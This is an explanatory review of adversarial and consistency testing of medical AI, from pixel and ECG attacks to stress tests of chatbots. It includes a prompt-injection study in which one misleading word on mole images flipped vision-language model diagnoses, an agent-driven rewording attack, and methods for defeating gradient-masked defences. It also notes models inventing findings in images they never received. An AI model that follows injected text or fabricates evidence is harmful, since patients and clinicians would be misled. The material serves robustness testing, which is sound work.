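In a set of chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", changing one pixel switched the classifier's output to "pneumonia" for 64% of normal images, and changing three pixels did so for 70%. Neither change switched any pneumonia image to "normal". The classifier already tended to label images "pneumonia". It had found every case of pneumonia but recognised only 65% of the normal images, and the rest probably lay close to the boundary between the two labels.

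On a larger collection with 14 possible findings, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 85% to 95% of images, depending on the original label. But Tsai and colleagues counted any change in the list of findings as a success. In 36 of the 91 successful attacks on images of nodules, the classifier still reported the nodule and only added something else.

The researchers interviewed one chest specialist but did not ask doctors to compare the images before and after they were altered. The specialist doubted that a single altered image would do much harm, because doctors look at several views and at the patient's history. It is fairly safe to assume that changing one pixel in a chest X-ray makes no clinical difference, but that assumption would be riskier for a mammogram, where a few bright specks can be an early sign of cancer.

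An electrocardiogram (ECG) needs a different rule. It records the heart's voltage over time, and ordinary PGD adds square steps to the trace that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, built smoothness into the attack:

x'(θ) = x + (1/5)·(θ∗K₁ + θ∗K₂ + … + θ∗K₅).

θ is a raw change with one value for each reading in the trace, and θ∗K replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The five bell-shaped averaging windows range from 5 to 19 readings wide. PGD adjusts θ instead of the trace, so it searches only among smooth changes. Smoothing an attack after PGD had finished might have undone it.

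The attack targeted a 13-layer network that sorted recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. It changed the network's answer for 74% of the recordings the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. When asked to tell the altered trace from the original, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 95% for traces altered by ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD).

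The smooth changes were not quite invisible, since guessing would give 50%, although Han and colleagues call them indistinguishable. The first result matters more for clinical equivalence, because a doctor may notice a difference and correctly ignore it. In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists similarly gave altered traces the same classification as the originals, probably because they read the intervals between peaks and most of the changes fell in the troughs. They thought the small irregularities might be instrument noise.

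### Questionnaires and possible patients

A change to a questionnaire answer can't be hidden the way noise can be hidden in an image. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) instead required altered answers to remain medically possible. The attacked system asks up to eight questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu wrote 247 rules that forbid, for example, a pregnant man or a sudden drop from obesity to underweight, and a program corrected answers that broke them.

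Six attack methods each changed between 33% and 65% of predictions that had been correct, averaged over seven budgets. The study reports a 97.6% success rate for producing plausible answers. This rate counts combinations of attack method and budget (41 of 42), not patients, and covers only the first check, which tested whether values stayed within physiological bounds. Only 35 of the 42 combinations preserved the expected correlations between answers. Some of the study's example rules cover blood glucose and blood pressure, which are not among the 50 answers the system uses.

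A more basic problem is that altered answers can describe a different patient, even when such a patient could exist. Liu scaled all answers from −1 to 1 and tested budgets from 0.1 to 2.0, the largest of which allows any answer to become any other. Liu defends the larger changes as realistic because they could represent "gradual health deterioration or lifestyle changes over time". But a model that predicts death ought to respond when health deteriorates. Even the smallest budget lets age change by more than three years and body mass index by 1.5. The strongest attack still changed about 37% of predictions at that level, which is more worrying than the average of 65% because smaller changes are more likely to leave the prognosis unchanged. The altered answers would count as adversarial examples only if someone separately judged that the person's risk had stayed the same.

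### Altering X-rays with an image generator

In August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* replaced the pixel budget with an image generator, Stable Diffusion. The generator makes pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt.

1. Compress the X-ray into a shorter list of numbers and add noise to it.
2. Write the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word with no fixed meaning.
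3. Have the generator remove the noise, guided by the prompt, and rebuild an X-ray.
4. Pass the result to the classifier and compute how to change the prompt's numerical encoding so that the next image misleads it more.
5. Repeat, leaving the generator and the classifier unchanged. Of the images that succeed, keep the one with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original.

The researchers attacked three networks on two tasks: detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and labeling many chest diseases at once. They compared their method with the single-step attack, PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. The table gives the AUC.

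| Task and network | Unaltered | Single-step | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
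| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every row, and its images also scored closest to the originals on three measures of image similarity. But the pixel attacks look suspiciously weak. PGD barely affected ResNet on atelectasis, although Finlayson's and Ma's groups had both used it to reduce the accuracy of ResNet-50 chest classifiers to zero. In three rows, PGD did less damage than the single-step attack it is meant to improve on. So the comparison doesn't establish that an image generator is more effective than a well-run pixel attack.

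Defences helped only a little. For EfficientNet on many diseases, blurring the images raised the AUC under the diffusion attack from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Training on a mixture with 75% adversarial images raised it to 0.536, far below the 0.799 on unaltered images. The same training raised the AUC under PGD to 0.599. The researchers added ready-made adversarial images to the training set. Standard adversarial training, which makes new ones as the model changes, might do better.

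A generator that can draw a realistic X-ray can also add or erase realistic signs of disease, and the method does not prevent this. The study therefore depends on its clinician's readings, which stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images but only 73.8% of those in the many-disease task. An attack in that task succeeds when the classifier reports every original finding as absent, which the generator can achieve by removing the findings from the image. Where the clinician's reading also changed, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

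The attack may not account for all of the 26.2% of readings that changed, because doctors sometimes read the same image differently on another day. Giving the clinician some unaltered images twice would have shown how often this happens. The researchers acknowledge that the study needs several radiologists, a formal measure of their agreement and structured scoring, because image-similarity scores do not directly measure whether anatomy and disease have been preserved.

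### When the output should change

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the correct answer has changed, which researchers call excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) with a network that can run backwards. The network turns each photograph into scores for 1,000 classes and a much longer list of leftover numbers, which together are enough to rebuild the photograph. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the leftover numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same scores as the first. A gradient search produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet-152.

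They trace part of the problem to the standard way of training classifiers, which rewards a network for getting the label right but not for using all the evidence. If one cue is enough on the training images, the network can ignore the rest.

Requiring a model to be stable over too large a radius forces it to make errors. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label. A model that is consistent within a radius larger than ε*(x) must give the changed image the same answer as x, so if it labels x correctly, it mislabels the changed image. Under ℓ∞, which limits the change to each pixel, a change of half a nodule's contrast is enough to erase it from an X-ray. If the nodule is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, darkening it by 0.05 and brightening everything else by 0.05 removes the difference. A limit of 0.02 is likewise enough to erase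 a finding that stands out by 0.04, or about ten grey levels.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, because people can relabel them and networks can resist fairly large changes. Their program took a digit, found the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and altered the first to look more like the second, within the allowed limit. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

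The program succeeded on 21% of the images at ε = 0.3, the limit on changes that Mądry and colleagues had used for digits. At ε = 0.4, it succeeded on 37% and the hand-made changes on 88%. A widely used benchmark had therefore given networks higher scores for ignoring changes that people could see and would act on.

One of the networks was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the wrong label when a change within that limit made people read a different digit. On the program's altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels for the altered images only 63% of the time. On the hand-made ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

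Networks trained to resist attack matched people's judgments less often than an ordinary network did. On the program's successful changes at ε = 0.4, the ordinary network matched them 51% of the time, and all five defended networks scored between 8% and 27%. Some of the five had been trained against a different kind of change, so their results don't contradict their designers' claims. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports the same pattern.

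The problem had not shown up in ordinary test accuracy because the standard digits are centred and tidy, with few in-between shapes. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small shifts and rotations during training made the defended networks' labels match people's more often, although networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

### Risk models that miss deterioration

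Medical models can be too invariant even without adversarial training. Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that predict from 48 hours of intensive-care data whether a patient will die in hospital (*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*). They took records of survivors with healthy readings and changed one or more vital signs to dangerous levels. The models missed 66% of the injuries in these test cases.

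One neural network, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them, was too stable for some changes in a patient's condition. When body temperature fell below 34°C, it gave a risk of only 0.01 to 0.08, below its high-risk threshold of 0.22. It did not react to abnormally slow breathing, and its risk estimate hardly changed with blood glucose or oxygen. The estimate moved in the wrong direction when the team varied scores for consciousness. A patient with no movement response got a risk of 0.01, while an otherwise identical patient who could still move a little got 0.58.

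The exact failure rates depend on debatable labels. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 test cases. For the rest, the researchers inferred labels from published healthy ranges and labelled patients as deaths if their readings stayed at critical levels. Many patients with such readings survive, and a patient whose oxygen is dangerously low for two days would rarely have otherwise normal readings. It is reasonable to require a model to predict a higher risk for these patients, but less clear that the risk must always cross the threshold for predicting death.

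In 12 of the cases, Pias and colleagues used the mathematics of an adversarial attack. They started from a healthy patient's record and changed the vital signs in the direction that most increased the model's error. Doctors then estimated the patient's risk. A gradient search can find missed deterioration as well as false alarms, provided that someone independent of the model decides the correct answer for the changed record.

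### Borderline cases

Sometimes nobody can say exactly when two images stop being similar enough to need the same answer. The nodule in the example is about 25 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. If a program faded it one level at a time, no radiologist would change a reading because of a single step, so each image seems clinically equivalent to the next. But if the software had to give the same answer at every step, it would still report a nodule after the nodule had disappeared. A series of clinically equivalent steps can therefore connect two images that aren't equivalent. Different radiologists would stop reporting the nodule at different steps, and none of them would be clearly wrong.

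The digit experiment had the same difficulty. When Tramèr and colleagues limited the number of pixels that could change, their labellers agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images and on the original digit for 34. The paper lists another 18 without a consensus. These counts add up to 107, so at least one is wrong, but some images clearly had no agreed label. A model does not fail on such an image, whether or not its output changes.

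Medicine has many more of these cases. Chest radiologists, for example, often disagree. A tester can set such cases aside by counting failures only where several readers independently give both versions of an image the same reading. This makes each counted failure more credible, but it leaves out the patients for whom a second opinion matters most. For them, it makes more sense to limit how steeply the model's score can change, as the Lipschitz condition does, than to require a constant label.

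## Language and vision-language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text and writes a reply, one fragment of a word at a time. A vision-language model also accepts images. Patients and clinicians use both to judge how urgent a symptom is, to summarise records and to ask about treatment. Consistency matters as much for these models as for image classifiers, but testers can't apply the condition f(x') = f(x) to them literally.

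The number of changed words is a poor measure of how similar two messages are. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" removes one word but reverses the meaning, while a patient could rewrite every sentence of a message and still describe the same illness. Testers therefore can't set a limit ε on changes to text as they do for pixels. Instead they choose kinds of rewriting that should preserve the clinical content, such as a change of tone, and must then check that the content is still the same.

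The replies vary in wording too, so the tester has to compare what they recommend. If R(y) is the recommendation in a reply y, the requirement becomes R(f(x')) = R(f(x)) for clinically equivalent x and x'. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that LLMs recommend, found that among replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% of those to clinicians used the brand name Zoloft, compared with 35.3% of those to people asking for themselves. A program that compares words would record a difference, although the drug is the same. It might also miss the difference between 5 mg and 50 mg in two otherwise identical replies.

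### Run-to-run variation

At each step, an LLM assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely fragment. At ordinary settings, the same message can therefore get different recommendations on different runs. A test of whether a change of wording matters has to separate its effect from this variation.

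Suppose a tester submits a patient's message about abdominal pain 20 times. The model recommends going to hospital at once in 16 runs and waiting until morning in 4. The tester then adds anxious phrases without changing the symptoms described, and submits the new version 20 times. The model now gives each recommendation in 10 runs. The estimated probability that the model recommends hospital is p = 0.8 for the original message and q = 0.5 for the anxious version.

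If the tester had run each version only once, the two recommendations would have differed with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

Much of the 50% disagreement between the original and anxious versions would occur without any change in wording. The model sends the patient to hospital in a share p = 0.80 of runs with the original wording and q = 0.50 with the anxious wording. Two runs of the original therefore differ with probability 2p(1 − p) = 0.32, and two runs of the anxious version with probability 2q(1 − q) = 0.50, which averages 0.41. The new wording adds only 0.09, and in general it adds exactly (p − q)². The 50% figure exaggerates the effect of the wording, but 9% makes a drop from 80% to 50% look trivial. It is better to report p and q themselves.

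Twenty runs of each version are barely enough, because a gap this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference. With 100 runs of each and the same proportions, that chance would be less than one in 10,000.

Some studies run each version three times and take the majority answer. If a single run recommends "hospital" with probability 0.8, the majority does so with probability 0.896. Two majority votes on the identical message therefore still disagree 19% of the time, compared with 32% for single runs. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness but hides how close the decision was. If the recommendation is a single word, a model that gives "hospital" a 51% probability will choose it every time, and a rewording that lowers this to 49% will reverse every answer.

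Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, measured this variation in three vision-language models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They submitted each of 52 close-up photographs of moles three times and asked whether the mole was benign or malignant. Depending on the model, 15.4% to 25.0% of the unaltered images did not get the same label all three times. For each of these images, one label differed from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed. Two single runs would therefore disagree on roughly 10% to 17% of all images, and a study that ran each version of an image once would find that many changed labels even if the versions were identical.

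### Tone and gender in patients' messages

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang et al., 2026) compared models with physicians on messages reworded in ways meant to preserve their medical content. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the language more colourful, and making the patient sound uncertain. Physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. None of the ten physicians saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

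On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with this standard 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Changes of gender affected both models less. MedGemma-27B never lost more than 3.6 points, but it was the least accurate on the original cases. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the cases often made this worse.

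A colourful rewrite might have made the patient sound sicker, which would have justified a change in the model's output. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewriting.

| Rater | Average | Test or referral | Visit | Manage at home |
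|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

Random variation between runs can't easily produce these falls, because it affects the original and rewritten cases alike. If anything, the falls understate the inconsistency, since an answer that changes from wrong to right cancels one that changes from right to wrong. The physicians' steadiness in this table is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers selected cases in which physicians were steady, and any rater would do well on cases chosen that way. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two messages are clinically equivalent. All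 five models were more than a year old when the study appeared in September 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

Rewrites that make the patient sound uncertain are an especially doubtful test of consistency, because a patient who is unsure whether the pain spread to the arm has given the doctor less information than one who is certain. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier collection of rewrites, produced its uncertain versions by instructing Llama-3-8B to make the patient "sound more unsure".

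Changes to a patient's demographic details raise a similar problem. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on which researchers tested 16 proprietary, open-source and medical LLMs. Some questions asked for a patient's risk of death or future healthcare costs. The researchers changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity in these questions, and counted a model as fair if its prediction stayed the same. On race, the average score was 0.11 and no model scored above 0.5. Sex affects the risk of death, so some changes in prediction may be legitimate when the patient's sex is changed. Changes in prediction by race are harder to justify, but the low score means little without knowing how often the models repeat their prediction for an unchanged case.

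Drug names offer a much cleaner test, because a pharmacist can look up which brand name belongs to which generic one. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) cites 2024 work in which Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in medical exam questions and concluded that LLMs are "surprisingly fragile" to the names. Zoloft is a brand name for sertraline, so there is no clinical reason for a model to answer a question correctly with one name and incorrectly with the other.

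### 240 cases told in different ways

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, had clinicians write 240 cases, each with a plain version and a more lifelike one. The cases were divided into six groups of 40, one for each way of making them more lifelike: adding irrelevant detail, using everyday language, making the patient's account conflict with the medical findings, adding strong emotion, scrambling the order of events, or changing the patient's demographic details.

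Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and three smaller models: Qwen3-8B, a version of it with extra medical training, and Qwen3-32B compressed to four bits per weight. All ran at temperature zero, and another LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the replies. On a sample of replies, its scores agreed well with those of two clinicians.

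On the plain versions the models looked alike. They found between 92.5% and 95.0% of the important facts on average, and five of the seven identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases. The researchers then scored the lifelike versions with an index:

recall × purity / log₁₀(number of tokens + 1).

Recall is the share of important facts that the reply includes, purity is the share of the reply's facts that are correct, and tokens are the word fragments in the reply. With irrelevant detail added, the index ranged from 0.64 for the medically trained Qwen3-8B to 4.98 for GPT-5, a 7.8-fold difference.

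That range overstates how much the stress test separated the models. The lowest score among the four large models was 4.01, so they differed by a factor of only 1.2. On the plain versions, without irrelevant detail, the compressed model already scored 2.67 on this index and GPT-5 about 5.1. The baselines therefore looked similar and the stress results divergent partly because they were reported on different measures. The formula also can't produce the published values. Recall and purity are at most 1, so a score of 4.98 would require a reply shorter than one token. If the researchers multiplied every score by the same unstated constant, the ratios would still hold.

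The counts of changed judgments are easier to interpret. The table covers the 40 cases in which the patient's account conflicts with the findings, such as when a patient denies drinking but blood tests point to alcohol.

| Model | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
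| Qwen3-Max | 34 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 36 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical training | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

Shen and colleagues emphasise the share of right answers that turned wrong, which was 27% for GPT-5 and 6% for DeepSeek. They suggest that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it too ready to accept what the patient said, although they had no version without that training for comparison. A measure of consistency should also count answers that changed from wrong to right. With both kinds of change counted, GPT-5 changed its answer in 14 cases, DeepSeek in 8, Qwen3-Max in 6 and Gemini 3 Pro in 4. Most of DeepSeek's changes were from wrong to right, so it was less consistent than the 6% figure suggests.

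The compressed model changed its judgment in only three cases. The researchers argue that this stability is false because the model extracts so little information that its judgments are "absent, not stable". Its low index scores suggest that it would write poor summaries. But it judged 37 of the 40 conflicting accounts correctly, while GPT-5 judged 29 correctly, and a model without any judgment would be very unlikely to score that high.

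Extra medical training made Qwen3-8B less reliable, since half of its correct answers became wrong. This suggests that a medical model is not necessarily safer, though the evidence comes from one pair of models and one mixture of training data.

Some of the pairs are also not clinically equivalent. In the published example of a demographic change, a 45-year-old male engineer has had crushing chest pain for ten minutes. The patient paired with him is a 68-year-old female cleaner who complains of itchy feet and mentions that her chest felt "a bit tight". Her age and the severity and duration of the pain all differ, so a doctor might well assess her differently. The everyday-language cases are better matched, and all four large models did well on them, keeping 37 of their 39 correct judgments about urgency.

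### Searching for a rewording that works

These studies fix the changes in advance, as a corruption benchmark does for images. The closest counterpart to PGD is a program that keeps altering a question until the model gets it wrong. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built one from LLM agents in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. It reads the model's previous replies, picks from six kinds of change, and has up to five rounds to produce a wrong answer.

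The study tested 16 models, including o3, o4-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3. Their median score on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, was 86%. Adding one instruction, that more than one option could be correct, lowered the median to 80% and reduced the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 by more than 35% each. The agents then attacked 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. The median model got 94% of them wrong, and o4-mini, the most resistant, got 69% wrong.

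Repeated attempts inflate such figures. A model that errs at random in 10% of rounds would fail at least once in five rounds 41% of the time. But it would have to err in 43% of rounds to reach 94% by chance alone, which is implausible for questions it had just answered correctly. Most of the failures must therefore come from the changes.

Whether they are failures of consistency depends on the change. Adding a distracting story to a question should not change the answer. Inverting the question changes the right answer, and the model may need to point out a physiologically impossible value. Pan and colleagues also attacked the six best models on 192 open-ended health cases, using distracting stories, misleading cues and impossible values. On average, 76% of the attempts made a model break a rule it had previously followed. The 94% and the 76% both measure how easily a determined questioner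 can mislead a model, which is broader than whether it treats equivalent questions alike.

### The Microsoft stress tests

When an exam question includes a picture, a tester can change the visual evidence and the wording separately. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this at Microsoft Research in *The Illusion of Readiness*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The preprint covers six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2) and six benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks consist of questions about medical images, and the sixth requires models to write chest X-ray reports. Most of the stress tests used questions from only two benchmarks, which draw on the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*.

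The table gives accuracy in percent before and after four changes. The first three used 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and the last used 40. The researchers left DeepSeek-VL2 out of the reordering test because its answers were meaningless.

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options reordered | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 | 61.7 → 64.0 | 58.9 → 55.4 | 46.3 → 46.9 |
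| Wrong options made irrelevant | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 61.7 → 89.1 | 58.9 → 85.1 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
| Image removed | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
| Image replaced | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 71.7 → 37.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

Only the first two changes should leave the answer unchanged. Reordering the options made little difference while the image was present, and four of the five models did slightly better afterwards. These figures give little support to the paper's statement that models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", although an unchanged average could hide many individual changes in both directions. Scores fell more clearly when the options were reordered and the image was also missing. GPT-5 then dropped from 37.7% to 32.0%, a loss of ten questions. A model that can't see the image has to guess, so it is not very surprising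 that its guesses depend on the order of the options.

With the image, replacing the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions raised accuracy, but this would make the exam easier for a human too. Without the image, the same replacement lowered GPT-5's accuracy to 20.0%, the rate expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that the model had been using the original options as clues.

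Removing or replacing the image changes the evidence, so giving the same answer regardless would be a fault in these tests. With no image, a model should decline to answer. GPT-4o often did, which is why it scored 3.4%. The other four models in the table answered, but the prompt had told them to reply only with one of the options. They got 34% to 38% right, well above the 20% expected from guessing. It is more troubling that some models, when asked to explain their answers, described findings in images they had never received.

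The effect of removing images also depends on the benchmark. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 *JAMA* questions. Many of the *JAMA* questions can evidently be answered from the text alone, so steady accuracy on them doesn't show that a model ignores images.

For the replacement test, Gu and colleagues chose a new image that made one of the wrong options correct. Accuracy fell by 24 to 34 points in every model except GPT-4o. Keeping the old answer would be the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in image classifiers, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the models did this or responded to the new image and misread it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder.

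The paper combines its first five tests into one robustness score, which mixes up the two kinds of change. A model loses points on one component if its accuracy falls when the image is removed, and on another if it stays accurate without an image it needs. A model that sensibly refuses to answer does badly on the first and well on the second.

### A misleading word in a skin image

Vision-language models can read words that come with an image, which gives them another weakness that ordinary image classifiers lack. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction or as evidence. Güler and colleagues tested it on their 52 photographs (26 harmless moles and 26 melanomas, all confirmed by a pathologist). They added one word naming the wrong diagnosis to the picture, to the file's metadata, or to both.

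Before the change, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 62.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 59.0% and GPT-5.4 in 58.3%. These results were already poor for a choice between two answers. Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. With the misleading word, every model's accuracy fell to between 0% and 1.9%, wherever the word appeared. By majority vote over three runs, the attack changed every correct answer to a wrong one.

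The researchers describe this as an upper bound, because whoever added the word knew the true diagnosis and always chose the opposite. The models almost always repeated the word, so a word chosen by coin toss would have left them right about half the time, not much worse than before. But the dishonest dermatologist who wants every mole classified as malignant doesn't need to know the true diagnoses, and could attach the same word to all of them. The caveat therefore applies more to the study's findings about accuracy than to its findings about control over the output.

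Repeating the question would not have exposed the problem, because the three runs gave the same label for 98% to 100% of the altered images. The models were less accurate on these images than on the originals, but more consistent. Their stated confidence did not fall on average, and for GPT-5.4 it rose by about six points on a 100-point scale. Most of the rest of the reply, such as the location of the mole, changed little and would not have alerted a reader to the error.

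A doctor would rightly give great weight to a word on an image if a pathologist had written it. The words in this study had no stated source, and a careful reader would have asked where they came from before relying on them. The study included no correct or neutral words, so it can't show whether the models would follow only a diagnosis or be disturbed by any stray text. This matters in ordinary use because, as Güler and colleagues point out, diagnostic text can reach a model by accident, for example on a screenshot of a teaching slide or in a file name carried over from an earlier report. They used the public web versions of April 2026 and warn that later updates may behave differently.

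## How to run the test and read the result

A single counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, but a search that finds none doesn't show that it is consistent, because the tester may have searched badly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a checklist from errors that had undermined published tests, and they warn against following it blindly. For medical software, a sound test would go roughly in this order:

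1. State the clinical output that must not change, such as a diagnosis, a referral or the outline of a tumour.
2. State which changes to the input the test allows, and why they leave the correct reading the same.
3. State what the attacker knows.
4. Measure accuracy on unaltered cases.
5. Run several different attacks, each from several random starting points, until doubling the number of steps produces no more failures.
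6. Repeat with smaller and larger values of ε, up to one at which every case fails.
7. Report the results with a margin of error calculated by patient.
8. Have clinicians read a sample of the altered inputs without knowing which ones they are.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the whole system works, apart from small secrets that the owner can easily replace, such as fresh random numbers. Testing this way is useful even if nobody would attack the system, because random trials can easily miss rare failures.

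Medical datasets often contain several images of each patient, which can widen the margin of error. Suppose a model gets 63% of 1,000 images right under attack. If every image comes from a different patient, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points either way. If the images come from 250 patients with four images each, and the model gets either all four of a patient's images right or all four wrong, the margin is about 6 points. A tester can account for this by repeatedly resampling patients, with all their images, and recording how much the result varies.

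For *When Background Matters*, three medical interns supervised by a senior expert reviewed 30 cases for each type of imaging. They rated how harmful the model's altered text was and how well the attack had preserved the image's quality. In a test of consistency, clinicians should also judge whether the correct reading of the image has changed.

### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

The linear classifier from the beginning gives one patient's scan a score of +0.30, and a change of about 0.006 per pixel flips the label. Multiplying all the classifier's weights and its constant by 1,000 leaves every label the same, and the same small change still flips this scan's label. But the score is now +300, and the slope of the standard loss at each pixel is below 10^−130, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its slope, so it stays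 where it started and finds no change that flips the label. The classifier seems to have become perfectly robust, although only the scale of its scores has changed.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist, but the slopes don't lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may include a step with no usable slope, such as JPEG compression. It may add randomness, so that the slope from one run is misleading. Or it may involve such a long chain of computation that the slopes shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

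An attacker can get around all three forms of gradient masking. For a step without a slope, they run the real step forwards but calculate the slopes from a smooth approximation of it. For randomness, they average the slopes over many runs. For a long chain, they rewrite the problem in variables whose slopes behave better. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

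They also list signs that an attack is not working properly:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats PGD | Many small steps should do at least as well as one large one |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Someone with the parameters could run the black-box attack too |
| Random changes succeed where PGD fails | A guided search should find what chance finds |
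| A larger ε causes no more failures | The larger budget includes every change the smaller one allowed |
| Some cases survive an unlimited ε | The attacker could replace the whole image |

### Combining attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε. At intervals, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far.

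One of these versions uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that gradient masking affects less. In its basic form, this loss is

−(z_y − z_r)/(z₁ − z₃),

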